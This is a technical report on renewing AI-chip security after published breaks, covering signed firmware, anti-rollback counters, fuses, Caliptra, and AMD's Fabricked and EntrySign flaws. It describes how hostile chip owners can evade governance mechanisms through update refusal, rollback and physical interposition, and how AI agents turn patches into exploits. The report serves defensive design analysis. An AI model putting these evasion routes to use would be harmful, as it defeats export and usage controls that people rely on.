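# Restoring chip security after a published break: firmware updates, anti-rollback fuses and revocation

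## What a class break is and what renewal is meant to restore

Chip renewal means making a model of chip secure again, without replacing the chips, after someone has published a way to break it. Suppose a maker has sold one model of AI processor to many data centres. All the units share a circuit design, and most of them run the same built-in software. A researcher then publishes an attack that disables the chip's security checks. Because the flaw is in the shared design, the attack works on every unit. Replacing them all would be slow and very expensive, so the maker tries to repair them remotely. It releases new software, blocks the chips from running the old version, and warns everyone who relies on the chips to stop trusting any that haven't been updated. How much security this restores depends on how the chip works and who owns it.

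### The parts of a chip that matter here

Firmware is the software closest to the hardware, and almost every electronic device contains some. Attacks on it can persist and escape ordinary security tools because it sits in memory that keeps its contents without power and runs beneath the operating system, as OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* explains. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that firmware is often permanent and that many devices rarely or never get an update.

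When a chip powers on, it first runs its boot ROM, a small program built into the silicon at the factory that nobody can change afterwards. In a chip with signed boot, the maker digitally signs each firmware release with a private key that it keeps secret. The boot ROM checks the signature with the matching public key and refuses to run firmware that fails. The firmware can check the next layer of software in the same way. All later checks depend on the first, and the component, key or code that they assume to be correct is called the "root of trust".

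A chip must also store a few values permanently. It does this with fuses, which are one-time programmable bits that the factory, or later the chip itself, can set but nobody can reset. Fuses can hold, for instance, a fingerprint of the maker's public key or a secret unique to that chip.

The chip can obtain its own signing key from such a secret, and the maker vouches for the public half. This makes remote attestation possible. Before sending confidential data over a network, a customer asks the chip for a signed statement of its identity and firmware version, checks the signature, and decides whether to go on. Intel offers attestation for SGX, a processor feature that shields a program from the rest of the machine, so that a remote party can gain confidence that the machine is fully patched. A software or firmware update can change some of the parts on which SGX depends, but not the processor's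 logic.

A break can compromise several of these parts at once. An attacker who controls the firmware can make the chip ignore its restrictions. One who also extracts the signing key can forge the chip's reports on another machine, and will still have the key after the original chip's firmware is updated.

### Where the two terms come from

A class break is an attack that, once found, works on every device of a given design. In *Class Breaks*, Bruce Schneier (2016) explained the idea with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and each lock must be picked separately. With the electronic locks that hotels use, an attacker may find a design flaw that lets one key card open every door, and may then share the method with people who have no skill. Schneier compared the difference to that between burglaries, which strike houses one at a time, and floods, which strike the whole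 neighbourhood or nobody. He noted that the comparison fails in one respect, because attackers, unlike floods, study the defences.

Schneier presented "class break" as an existing term in computer security, and he had already used it in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003). One review, *Beyond Fear, Bruce Schneier*, found that the concept overlapped with older ones such as the single point of failure. They do overlap, but "single point of failure" describes how one system fails, while the main concern with chips is that breaking the first unit makes all the others easier to break.

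"Renewability" comes from copy protection, where it first had a narrower meaning than the one needed here. Digital Content Protection (2000), the company behind the HDCP system for encrypting video on its way to a screen, used the word in its first specification for the ability to recognise compromised devices and withhold protected video from them. Philips' *OCPS Version 1.1 Draft* (2002), a proposal for protecting video between home devices, argued in a section headed "Revocation is Renewability" that revoking compromised units is the only kind of renewal possible in a cheap consumer product. Each device had its own key, so revoking one left the others working. The narrow sense was still in use in ATSC's *System Renewability Message Transport* (2007), a broadcasting standard in which a "renewability message" revokes a device's permission to obtain content.

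Revocation works well enough against one stolen key but poorly against a class break, because the defender would have to revoke every unit of the model, including those whose owners did nothing wrong. The DVD scrambling system had already shown this problem. It was supposed to let studios press new discs that players with revoked manufacturer keys could not decode, but weak cryptography let attackers get around this. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003), in *Self-Protecting Digital Content*, judged that the scheme would probably have failed even with sound cryptography, because consumers would not have accepted the revocation of a major manufacturer. No one could repair the scheme without making the installed players obsolete.

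Kocher and colleagues at the firm Cryptography Research therefore asked for more. Their requirements define renewability as re-establishing security after attackers compromise individual devices or someone finds flaws in a product's design. They proposed putting the security code on the disc and reducing the player's part to a simple interpreter, so that each new title could carry countermeasures against the latest attack. Markoff (2003), in *Plan Would Use Software, Not Devices, to Fight Piracy*, reported in April of that year that the firm was about to make the plan public. ISE (2005) reviewed the design and singled out the case where a whole class of players is compromised and the code on a disc could replace their processing logic.

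The word "renewability" is therefore at least three years older than the 2003 paper, but this report uses the paper's wider sense, which is the ability to restore a deployed device's security after a break without replacing the device. Renewal protects only what happens after the repair. Kocher and colleagues expected older titles to remain easier to pirate than new ones, and repairing a chip likewise does not undo whatever its user computed while the restrictions were off.

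### The six steps of a renewal

A full renewal of a chip model takes six steps, and the owner of the chip has a different hold over each.

1. Find the flaw. A published attack does this for the maker. An owner who discovers a break privately and profits from it has every reason to keep quiet.
2. Write the fix. The maker can do this alone, provided that the flaw lies in something an update can change.
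3. Deliver it. The maker can post new firmware for anyone to download, but it reaches a chip only if the owner fetches it or leaves a network connection open.
4. Get it installed. This normally needs the owner's consent, and often a restart of the machine.
5. Forbid the old version. The chip records a higher minimum version number in storage that can only count upwards, and from then on refuses the flawed release. It cannot do so before the new firmware, or at least a signed instruction, has reached it, so an owner who blocks delivery blocks this too.
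6. Withdraw trust from exposed keys. The maker, or whoever checks attestation reports, can do this without asking the owner. It hurts only an owner who needs something from the people doing the checking.

Intel runs a similar process called Trusted Computing Base Recovery. The trusted computing base is the set of components a security feature depends on. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists five rounds disclosed between February 2024 and February 2026. The latest, the twenty-first in Intel's numbering, concerns TDX, which shields whole virtual machines the way SGX shields single programs. On 10 February 2026 Intel disclosed the flaws and published new reference data for judging attestation reports. Owners have to install an updated TDX module. In the previous round, they had to get a new BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer, from the computer's manufacturer.

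Anyone who requests Intel's newest reference data can reject unrepaired machines from the first day, but those who accept the default don't get the new baseline until 10 February 2027. Intel says it allows such grace periods because an immediate switch to "out of date" could cut off a large share of a service's users. As a result, a machine whose owner has done nothing can still pass the default check for a year. Some machines never get a fix. Intel's guidance has a category for flaws with no planned mitigation, and the company may not even assess processors past their servicing lifetime.

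### What the break does to the attacker's costs

This example uses invented, round prices for a fleet of 10,000 chips. Before the class break, an attacker has to work on each chip separately, at $20,000 a chip. The break costs $2 million to find and then $50 per chip to apply.

| Situation | Calculation | Cost of attacking all 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 10,000 × $20,000 | $200 million |
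| After the break | $2 million + 10,000 × $50 | $2.5 million |
| After a fix that holds on every chip | 10,000 × $20,000 | $200 million, with the $2 million search already spent |

The break makes the 10,000-chip fleet 80 times cheaper to attack. Attacking *n* chips costs $20,000 × *n* without the break and $2 million + $50 × *n* with it, so paying to search for a break saves money only for an attacker with at least 101 chips to unlock. Publication removes that threshold, because the next attacker skips the $2 million and pays $50 per chip, or $500,000 for the whole fleet.

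Renewal is meant to restore the per-device cost, the $20,000 an attacker must spend on each further device once the attack is known. Two things can undermine that restoration.

One is incomplete installation. If 9,000 chips receive the fix and 1,000 do not, attacking the whole fleet costs about $180 million, an apparent recovery of 90 per cent. An attacker who needs only 1,000 chips, and can choose the unrepaired ones, pays $50,000. The share of chips repaired is therefore a poor measure of safety unless one also knows who holds the rest.

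The other is the next break. If attackers find a new one every year for $2 million, and the maker fixes each one, keeping all 10,000 chips open for five years costs the attackers 5 × $2.5 million, or $12.5 million. That is a sixteenth of the original $200 million, even though every fix worked. Intel's five rounds in two years show how regularly flaws turn up in a complicated processor, though most of them may be less severe than the break imagined here.

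Kocher and colleagues thought this kind of running contest acceptable for films. They noted that credit card networks had kept using an insecure magnetic stripe and still held fraud below 0.1 per cent. They argued that film studios could tolerate a considerably higher rate, since a pirated copy is a lost opportunity rather than a direct loss of cash. This argument probably doesn't carry over to AI chips, because each pirated copy does its damage separately, while a thousand unlocked processors in one building can work together on a single model.

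### Cooperative and hostile owners

The last row of the table assumes that every chip gets the fix. If the owner cooperates, that is a matter of effort and scheduling. A bank, for example, may be slow to install an update that forces a restart, but it wants its processors repaired because the attacker is someone else and the data at risk belong to the bank or its customers.

Ordinary practice is designed for this owner. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* describe how to protect a computer's firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and recover from them. According to TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks*, under guidance of this kind the manufacturer authenticates an update and the owner authorises its installation. This division of labour is sensible for a bank, but it also lets any owner refuse an update.

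A hostile owner physically holds the chip and wants its restrictions to fail. This owner can decline the update, keep the machine off the internet, save a copy of the flawed firmware, and pay a laboratory to work on the hardware undisturbed. In the cost example, if the hostile owner holds all 10,000 chips, publishing a fix does not by itself change the cost, which stays at $50 a chip as long as the old firmware runs.

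AI chips under export or usage rules may well have owners of this sort. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed building enforcement into data-centre chips, so that a processor would stop working if, for example, its owner had acquired it in breach of export controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses further mechanisms, such as reports of a chip's location and limits on how many chips can be linked together. Each of these can give a chip's owner a reason to want its security broken. CNAS wrote that chip smuggling was already happening, and O'Gara and colleagues point to evidence of large-scale diversion to countries under controls. CNAS counts anyone who tries to get round the mechanism as an adversary, including a company evading a regulation.

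Many owners will fall between the two types. A cloud company may welcome a patch that protects its customers' data but resent one that further limits its own computing. If the maker puts both into the same firmware release, the owner has to weigh the protection against the restriction. The maker cannot assume that an owner who installed the last update will install the next one.

Whether renewal deters an attacker depends on the attacker's resources as well as its motives. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. A government could easily afford the $2 million search in the example and might also be willing to pay $20,000 per chip, in which case even a perfect renewal would not deter it. CNAS concedes that commercial versions of the technology are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

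Film studios had a way to make reluctant owners accept security updates that a chip maker lacks. Under the plan of Kocher and colleagues, a player that would not run the new security code could not play the new disc, so owners who wanted new films had to accept the repair. An AI processor needs no such supply and can go on training models with its original firmware. CNAS proposes a security module that would block the chip unless its firmware is current and, where the rules require it, its operating licence has not expired. An owner who refused an update would then lose the use of the chip. But the module, like the chip, is in the hostile owner's building, and if the class break defeats the module itself, it removes the need to update along with the other restrictions.

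## Signed firmware updates: what they can repair and what they cannot

A signed update cannot change a chip's silicon or wiring, and it can repair the chip only through parts that still work. The chip uses code and keys already inside it to check that new firmware comes from its maker. The repair is routine unless the flaw is in the checking code itself, in which case the maker needs an earlier, sound piece of code to install the repair.

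### How an update reaches a chip

AMD's EPYC server processors are a useful example because outside researchers have traced how they start. Each has a small second processor, the security processor, which starts before the main cores and runs firmware that only AMD can sign. The main cores then run different firmware called UEFI, which replaced the BIOS but is often still called that. Board makers assemble UEFI from AMD's code and their own. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, describes both kinds of firmware and the order in which they run.

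To make an update, the maker corrects the source code and compiles it into the file that the chip will run. A signing program then reduces this file to a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing even one character of the file should produce a different hash, and nobody should be able to make a second file with the same hash. The program combines the hash with the maker's private key to produce a signature, which the maker ships with the file.

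AMD's firmware updates reach a server in two steps. AMD first sends its package to the companies that make boards and servers. Each company then merges it with its own firmware and publishes a BIOS image, which the owner downloads and writes to a memory chip on the board. The release dates in AMD's advisories are for the first step only, so an owner normally gets the fix after the listed date.

The new firmware is now in storage while the old firmware keeps running. At the next start, the boot ROM computes the fingerprint of the security processor's firmware again and compares it with the signed one before letting the new code run. The checks that follow have gaps. In AMD's design for shielded virtual machines, nothing verifies UEFI. AMD treats it as untrusted and relies on the security processor to withstand whatever it does.

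Some updates don't have to wait for a new BIOS. Microcode is a layer of instructions inside the processor that controls how it carries out more complicated operations. An operating system can load a signed microcode patch itself, sometimes without a restart, and this can save months. For the flaw described in AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, one group of EPYC processors got a stand-alone microcode patch on 14 July 2025 and the full firmware package on 15 December.

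### Which flaws an update can reach

An update removes a flaw if the repaired chip no longer contains the faulty code, and hides it if the fault remains but new code prevents attackers from reaching it.

| Where the flaw sits | What an update does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Updatable firmware | Removes it | New code replaces the faulty code |
| Microcode | Hides it, usually completely | The patch overrides the built-in version but disappears when the power goes off, so the machine has to load it at every start |
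| Boot ROM | Hides it at best | Nobody can rewrite the ROM, and later code can only try to avoid the conditions in which the fault matters |
| Circuit design | Hides it at best | Firmware can switch off the faulty feature or steer around it, often at some cost in speed |
| Physical exposure of memory | Nothing | The data still cross wires that the owner can reach |

For a cooperative owner, hiding a flaw well is as good as removing it. But a hostile owner controls how the machine starts, and the flaw is still there for anyone who can start the chip without the fix. This is why boot ROM flaws, which have been found in phones, games consoles and AMD's Milan server processors, are much worse for a maker than flaws in the firmware that runs next.

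Firmware updates can sometimes repair a weakness that takes physical access to exploit. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed that someone with physical access to a server might be able to run their own code on the security processor. AMD classed the attack as outside the threat model, the list of attacks the product promises to resist, but it had begun releasing protective firmware in November 2025. Firmware could help because the attack targeted a component that runs firmware. It offers no such help when a server's owner puts a device between the processor and its memory to record or alter the data passing between them.

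The exclusion of physical attacks matters more than the individual flaw. AMD chose to help in this case but had not committed to doing so. A maker of governed AI chips would have to expect physical attacks by the owner and design for them from the start.

### Fabricked, a flaw in replaceable firmware

SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to Intel's TDX. It encrypts the memory of a customer's virtual machine and is meant to keep out everyone else, including the cloud company that owns the server. A table in memory records who may access each page, and the security processor fills it in when SEV-SNP starts. The entries travel over the Infinity Fabric, the processor's internal network linking cores, memory and attached devices. Because devices vary from board to board, the UEFI firmware sets some of the network's routes and should then have them locked.

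The security processor's firmware assumed that the UEFI had closed the routes and never checked. A cloud operator with an altered UEFI could leave them open and divert the table's entries. The table then never reached its secure state, although the start-up reported success.

This let the operator read and write all the memory of a customer's virtual machine and forge attestation reports, so that a tampered machine passed as the genuine one. Schlüter and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested the attack on a processor of AMD's newest design, Zen 5. The forgery worked every time. Gaining access to the memory depended partly on chance, but over 1,006 trials it took about two attempts on average and less than two milliseconds, and the customer could not detect the failed attempts. The attack ran entirely in software, so a hostile operator did not need to open the machine's case.

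Schlüter and colleagues traced the attack to the missing check and to the order in which the network applied its rules to the security processor's memory traffic. It applied its rules for devices before its rules for memory, which it does not do for the main cores. The researchers could not tell whether this was a hardware bug or intended behaviour, and thought that correcting it might require a new generation of processor. But they found that if the firmware makes sure the routes are locked and then rebuilds its own memory map, an attacker can no longer exploit the order of the rules.

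AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to the missing check and lists firmware packages as the remedy, with no microcode change. The update therefore removes one cause, but if the other lies in the circuit, the update probably only hides it.

The researchers reported the flaw on 3 August 2025. AMD released the fix for its newest EPYC line, the 9005 series, on 26 November, 115 days later. The 7003 series followed on 2 December, and the 8004 and 9004 series on 15 December. Versions for embedded equipment came in January and February 2026, except for the newest, which still had only a target date when AMD published its advisory on 14 April, 254 days after the report. The advisory gave the minimum version numbers that customers should look for in attestation reports.

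Eight months is a long delay for what is essentially one forgotten check, especially since the people who found it cooperated with the maker throughout. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers have to hear of a flaw before their customers do, because the providers install the fix, even though the providers may be the attackers. This problem accounts for part of the delay. The maker of a restricted AI chip would face the same problem, since it would have to give the repair to the owner whom the chip restrains.

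### EntrySign, a flaw in the update check itself

Five Google researchers found a more awkward flaw, EntrySign, in the routine AMD processors use to verify microcode. The flaw, catalogued mainly as CVE-2024-56161, affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5.

EntrySign arose because AMD computed the fingerprint of a microcode patch with a function intended for a different job, letting two parties who share a secret key authenticate messages to each other. The function gives no protection against someone who knows the key, because that person can adjust a different file until its fingerprint matches. All the processors had to hold the same key to compute the same fingerprint. According to Google's account, quoted by Solar Designer (2025) in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, AMD kept one key from the first Zen generation until at least the fourth. Extracting it from a single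 chip was therefore enough to attack all the others, which makes EntrySign a clear example of a class break.

The researchers could create their own microcode that a processor accepted as AMD's. Loading it requires administrator rights on the machine, which the owner always has. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025), a server maker's notice, lists potential consequences, including that the processor may execute instructions incorrectly. AMD warned that SEV-SNP customers could lose both confidentiality and integrity.

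AMD's broken update check would accept an attacker's file as genuine, but it guards only microcode. The security processor starts earlier and gets its firmware by a separate path, so AMD could use it to deliver the repair. AMD wrote a new verification routine with a sound fingerprint function, and the security processor puts it in place before the main cores can load any microcode. The old routine is in the processor's ROM, so the update cannot remove the flaw and has to override the routine again at each start. If the same mistake had been in the first check that the chip performs, nothing earlier could have delivered the repair.

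Google told AMD on 25 September 2024 and published an outline on 3 February 2025, 131 days later. The fixes reached manufacturers on these dates:

| Product | Design | AMD's release to manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7001, 7002, 7003 | Zen 1, 2, 3 | 13 December 2024 |
| EPYC 9004 | Zen 4 | 16 December 2024 |
| EPYC Embedded 7002, 7003, 9004 | Zen 2, 3, 4 | 24 December 2024 |
| EPYC 4004 | Zen 4 | January 2025 |
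| EPYC 9005 | Zen 5 | April 2025 (target) |
| EPYC Embedded 3000 | Zen 1 | May 2025 (target) |

Google released the full details of the flaw, together with tools for making microcode, on 5 March 2025. AMD did not add Zen 5 to the list of affected products until 7 April. For about a month, owners of AMD's newest server chips could read how the flaw worked, but AMD had not told them their chips were affected.

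Installation then depended on the board makers. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* guidance (April 2026) explains that an operating-system update cannot fully fix the flaw and that owners need a new BIOS. A machine with the old BIOS can't verify AMD's new signature format, so it can't load newer microcode. AMD arranged for such machines to fall back on the last compatible version, from October 2025. An owner who skips the BIOS update will therefore miss microcode fixes for unrelated flaws found later.

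That is a good reason for a bank to update, but a weak one for an owner who wants the flaw, as some do. At the end of 2025, Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* presented tools for writing and testing microcode on one's own AMD machine, and noted that unpatched systems could still be used for this. Those owners were curious researchers, but anyone who has the hardware can also choose to leave it unpatched.

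### Stolen keys and broken algorithms

Signed updates also depend on the maker being the only one who can sign. If someone steals the private key, firmware signed with it passes every check on every chip of the model, even though the chips themselves have no flaw. The maker can generate a new key in an afternoon, but it must then make the chips accept the new key and refuse the old one. That is possible only if the designers planned for it, for example by giving the chip room for several key fingerprints and a fuse to retire each one. A chip with a single, permanent key will always accept firmware signed with the stolen key. And because a key is retired through an update, an owner who has obtained the stolen key will refuse to install that update.

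EntrySign had a similar effect without any theft. The researchers could create keys with the same fingerprint as AMD's. Issuing a new key would not have helped, because they could have matched its fingerprint too, so AMD had to change how fingerprints were computed.

A maker can't change the signature algorithm when it is fixed in the boot ROM. Common algorithms, such as RSA and those based on elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. Anyone who learns to solve them can calculate the maker's private key from its public key. The maker could add a stronger signature to the later stages of start-up, but the ROM would still accept a forged first stage, and whoever controls the first stage can skip the later checks. A chip whose ROM supports two algorithms, with a fuse to disable the weaker one, could still verify firmware securely if that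 one were broken.

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers), citing private disclosures by leading AI companies of discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use (NSA, 2026). The agency singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because their algorithms may be impossible for a buyer to change later, and told operators to plan for replacing hardware where necessary.

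It is unclear how soon a chip owner could exploit this. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a joint statement by US agencies that denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Officials have not said which algorithms are affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) includes a reading of the advisory by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who thinks that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed, but that RSA might be adequate in the interim. Valsorda inferred this from the advisory's wording, without access to the discoveries. If he is right, chips whose ROM accepts only a 256-bit elliptic-curve signature are the most exposed.

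In the past week, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the replacement algorithms in the new US standards, including one for signatures. The company said its method does not break them in practice. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said it was still confident in its standards. A chip designer could accept that judgement and still decide that fixing a single algorithm in silicon again would be unwise.

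Official deadlines affect new purchases more than chips already in use, because a ROM manufactured this year will still accept quantum-vulnerable signatures after the deadlines pass. Otto reports that new US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. For civilian use, NIST set out its timetable in October 2026 in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The milestone for federal digital signatures is 2031, and NIST will disallow the vulnerable algorithms after 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026).

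### What a patch reveals

Publishing a fix also helps attackers. Anyone who has both the old and the new firmware can compare them, and the difference usually reveals the flaw. The firmware that fixes Fabricked, for instance, adds a check on a lock, and a skilled reader could guess from it what happens on a chip that doesn't perform the check. This technique dates from 2009 or earlier. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of how well AI agents can reproduce flaws already patched in the Linux kernel, cites a conference talk from that year on hindering such comparisons.

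Makers try to limit the damage by distributing fixes before they announce a flaw, but many companies then have to keep it secret. AMD gave its customers the EntrySign fix under embargo on 17 December 2024. On 21 January 2025, thirteen days before the planned disclosure, Google's Tavis Ormandy noticed that the board maker ASUS had mentioned the flaw by name on a public download page. Solar Designer recalls that ASUS deleted the mention within a day or so. By then, people on a hobbyist forum were discussing how to extract such patches.

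An expert used to need days or weeks to turn a patch into a working attack, which gave owners some time to install the patch. AI has removed much of that time. An early sign came from an experiment cited in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). An agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of a set of flaws that were public but not yet patched, while the older GPT-3.5 and commercial scanning tools exploited none.

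By the autumn of 2026, attackers were using AI to turn security updates into exploits. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing the pace at which vulnerabilities were discovered and exploited. In November, the group described a tool it had found on an attacker's server (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*; Faisal, 2026, *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*). The tool monitored popular web applications for security updates, compared the code before and after each one, identified the flaw that had been fixed, then wrote and launched an attack without human involvement.

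Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, report how quickly attackers exploited software flaws in two cases, using data from the security firm GreyNoise and from Amazon. At the end of August, one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program through two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents, running on a cheap model with downloadable weights, went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in under four hours, and the campaign eventually compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries. Seven weeks later, two flaws in the web language PHP leaked, and attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers twelve hours before the patch was released.

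These attacks were all on web and server software, which is much easier to attack than chip firmware. An agent can set up a copy of a print server in minutes and try thousands of variations. Chip firmware comes as compiled code, sometimes encrypted, and testing an attack on it requires the hardware, which may stop working after a failed attempt. A delay of hours is therefore probably too short an estimate for a chip. But a hostile owner has the hardware, and may have enough units to ruin a few in testing.

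Speed also matters less to this owner than to an ordinary criminal, who must strike before the victims update. An owner who has decided not to update can spend a year studying the patch. Each patch that a maker publishes makes the flaw cheaper to find for such owners, and AI lowers the cost further. In the earlier example, the $2 million search paid for itself only with 101 or more chips to unlock. If an AI agent with the patch could find the same flaw for $50,000, also an invented figure, the threshold would fall to three chips.

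Keeping the purpose of a fix secret may not help for long. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before its patch was public, given only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. A chip maker can hardly avoid revealing that much, because customers need to know the new minimum version to reject unrepaired chips. Once it is published, every owner can infer that the previous release has a flaw worth looking for.

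## Anti-rollback counters: forbidding the old firmware

A manufacturer's signature shows that firmware is genuine, and it stays valid after someone finds a serious flaw in that firmware. The versions AMD replaced to fix Fabricked still carry valid AMD signatures. If a chip checks only the signature, an owner who kept a copy of the flawed version can reinstall it and undo the fix.

Android's *Use Verified Boot* describes how rolling back a phone's software helps an attacker. The attacker breaks into the current software, gaining access that would end at a restart, and uses it to install an older, weaker version before restarting the phone. A flaw in the old version then gives the attacker permanent control, including the power to turn off updates. A hostile owner can skip the break-in, because anyone who holds the machine can write to its storage.

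The maker could retire the key that signed the old version, but the chip would then refuse every other release signed with that key, and the chip has room for only a few replacement keys. Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design for data-centre chips, allows for four of the maker's elliptic-curve keys, according to version 2.0 of its specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). A version number can rule out a single release without retiring a key.

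### The counter rule

Each firmware release contains a security version number in the signed part of the file, so changing the number invalidates the signature. It is separate from the release number that customers see, and the maker raises it only when a release fixes a security flaw. The chip stores the minimum security version it accepts in an anti-rollback counter, which can only go up.

When the chip starts, it runs the firmware only if the firmware's number is at least the stored minimum. Once a new release has started successfully, the chip raises the minimum to that release's number.

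Suppose version 4 has a flaw that version 5 fixes. The device has two storage slots, so it can keep version 4 until version 5 is known to work.

| Event | Stored minimum | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The owner installs version 5 in the spare slot | 4 | Version 4 keeps running |
| The device restarts and version 5 crashes | 4 | The device falls back to version 4, which still meets the minimum |
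| The owner installs version 5 again and it starts properly | 4, then 5 | The chip raises the minimum |
| The owner puts version 4 back | 5 | The chip refuses to run it |

If the chip had raised its minimum before trying version 5, the crash would have left it with a new version that didn't work and an old one that it would not run. But if the chip waits, it can still go back to the flawed firmware until the minimum rises. In the earlier cost example, 9,000 of 10,000 chips had received the fix. If none of them had raised its minimum, an owner could return any of them to the old firmware, and the published attack would again cost about $50 a chip across the whole fleet.

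The rule also does not stop a chip from moving forward to a flawed release. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, a proposal for restricting AI chips through their firmware, notes that a vulnerable release stays usable indefinitely on chips last updated before it came out. Suppose the maker introduces a flaw in version 6 and fixes it in version 7. A chip whose minimum is 4 has never had the flaw, but its owner can install version 6 at any time, even years after version 7 appears. Petrie therefore wants makers to test every release thoroughly and to raise the minimum on unsold chips at the factory. Of these increases, only the one at the factory needs nothing from the owner.

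### Where a chip can keep its minimum

Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable for storing the version number, because an owner can copy the memory's contents before an update and write them back afterwards. Signing the stored number doesn't solve this, since the old copy has a valid signature too. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of security weaknesses, treats a changeable version number as a vulnerability, because an attacker can lower it to bring back old firmware or raise it to stop the device from accepting future updates.

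Designers have three better options.

| Place | What keeps the number from falling | Capacity | Main weakness against a hostile owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses on the chip | Nobody can reset a fuse | One step per fuse | The owner can interfere with the power while the chip sets or reads them |
| A separate security chip | It accepts only commands that increase its counter | Depends on the part, often very large | The owner can reach the wires between the two chips |
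| Replay-protected flash memory | Writing requires a secret key, and the processor can recognise an old answer | Practically unlimited | An owner who obtains the key can write any number |

Nvidia's H100 AI chip appears to use a separate security chip. According to the company's product description, quoted by Petrie, a security device checks the graphics processor's firmware, with rollback protection, before the processor may start. Using a separate chip lets a maker add protection without redesigning the main chip. But CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass the checks of a separate root of trust by placing a device on its connections. It considers a root of trust built into the main chip much harder to defeat.

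Replay-protected flash is common in phones. The processor and the memory share a secret key, and the memory accepts a new value only if it comes with a code computed from that key. When the processor reads the value, it sends a fresh random number, which the memory must include in its authenticated answer. A recording of an earlier answer would contain the wrong number. U-Boot is a program that starts the operating system on many small devices, and its *Android Verified Boot 2.0* describes an arrangement that keeps Android's minimum versions in this kind of flash.

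A maker can also use a small number of fuses to protect many pieces of software. Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and similar equipment, run a dozen or more pieces of software while starting. Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* says the processor doesn't have enough fuses to give each of them a counter. The fuses instead hold the minimum version of one signed configuration file, which lists the minimum versions of most of the other components. To forbid an old component, the product's developer has to issue a new list and raise the list's own version. Otherwise an owner could restore the old list and then the old component.

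### How many security releases the fuses allow

Computers normally write numbers in binary, where 3 is 011 and 4 is 100. Going from 3 to 4 means changing two ones back to zeros, which fuses can't do. Anti-rollback counters therefore use unary coding, in which the value is the number of fuses set. With four fuses, 1 is 0001, 2 is 0011, 3 is 0111 and 4 is 1111, and each step sets one more fuse.

Using one fuse for each increase takes much more space than counting in binary. Eight binary digits can represent every number up to 255, while the chip maker Microchip describes a firmware version counter that uses 255 fuses to cover the same range. No encoding could get more increases out of the same fuses, because each increase has to set at least one unset fuse.

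The number of fuses limits how many times the maker can ever forbid an old version. Dividing the number of fuses by the number of security releases per year gives the counter's life in years.

| Available steps | At four security releases a year | At one a month |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 years | 8 months |
| 64 | 16 years | 5 years 4 months |
| 128 | 32 years | 10 years 8 months |

Caliptra requires its internal counters to reach at least 64, and under its specification, makers are expected to use the anti-rollback feature "sparingly". Caliptra's fuse map gives the main firmware 128 bits, and Jetson's configuration file also gets 128 steps. CHIPS Alliance's companion document, *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, gives an example with eight steps for each of the other components on a Caliptra chip, but a chip designer can choose more.

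At four releases a year, 64 steps last sixteen years, which is longer than most data centres keep a processor, so they are probably enough. At one release a month, they might run out while the chips are still valuable. Makers may have to plan for the faster rate if AI tools keep finding flaws more quickly. They can save steps by fixing several flaws in one release or by raising the minimum version only for serious flaws, but both choices leave some flawed versions usable for longer.

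A Caliptra chip that has used all its steps keeps enforcing the highest minimum it reached. It can still install later releases, but it can no longer forbid the ones they replace.

AI chips under usage rules may also need fuses for other purposes. Petrie suggests recording used operating licences in the same kind of one-way memory, so that owners cannot use a licence twice, and guesses that existing chips might have tens or hundreds of bits free. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 free bits and weekly licences would run out in less than two years. Petrie proposes making each licence last longer, but then an owner who loses permission can also keep computing for longer.

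### How Caliptra applies the rule

Caliptra is worth examining in detail because its rules are public and several large companies plan to use it. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server processors. Nvidia contributes to the specification.

A Caliptra chip checks its main firmware as follows:

1. The boot ROM verifies the signatures on the new firmware.
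2. It compares the firmware's security version number with the minimum in the fuses. If the number is lower, the chip refuses to start the firmware, even though the signatures are valid.
3. If the number is higher, the boot ROM requests an increase in the minimum. In the full version of the design, a second small processor on the chip sets the fuses, using its own permanent start-up code.
4. The chip then runs the new firmware.

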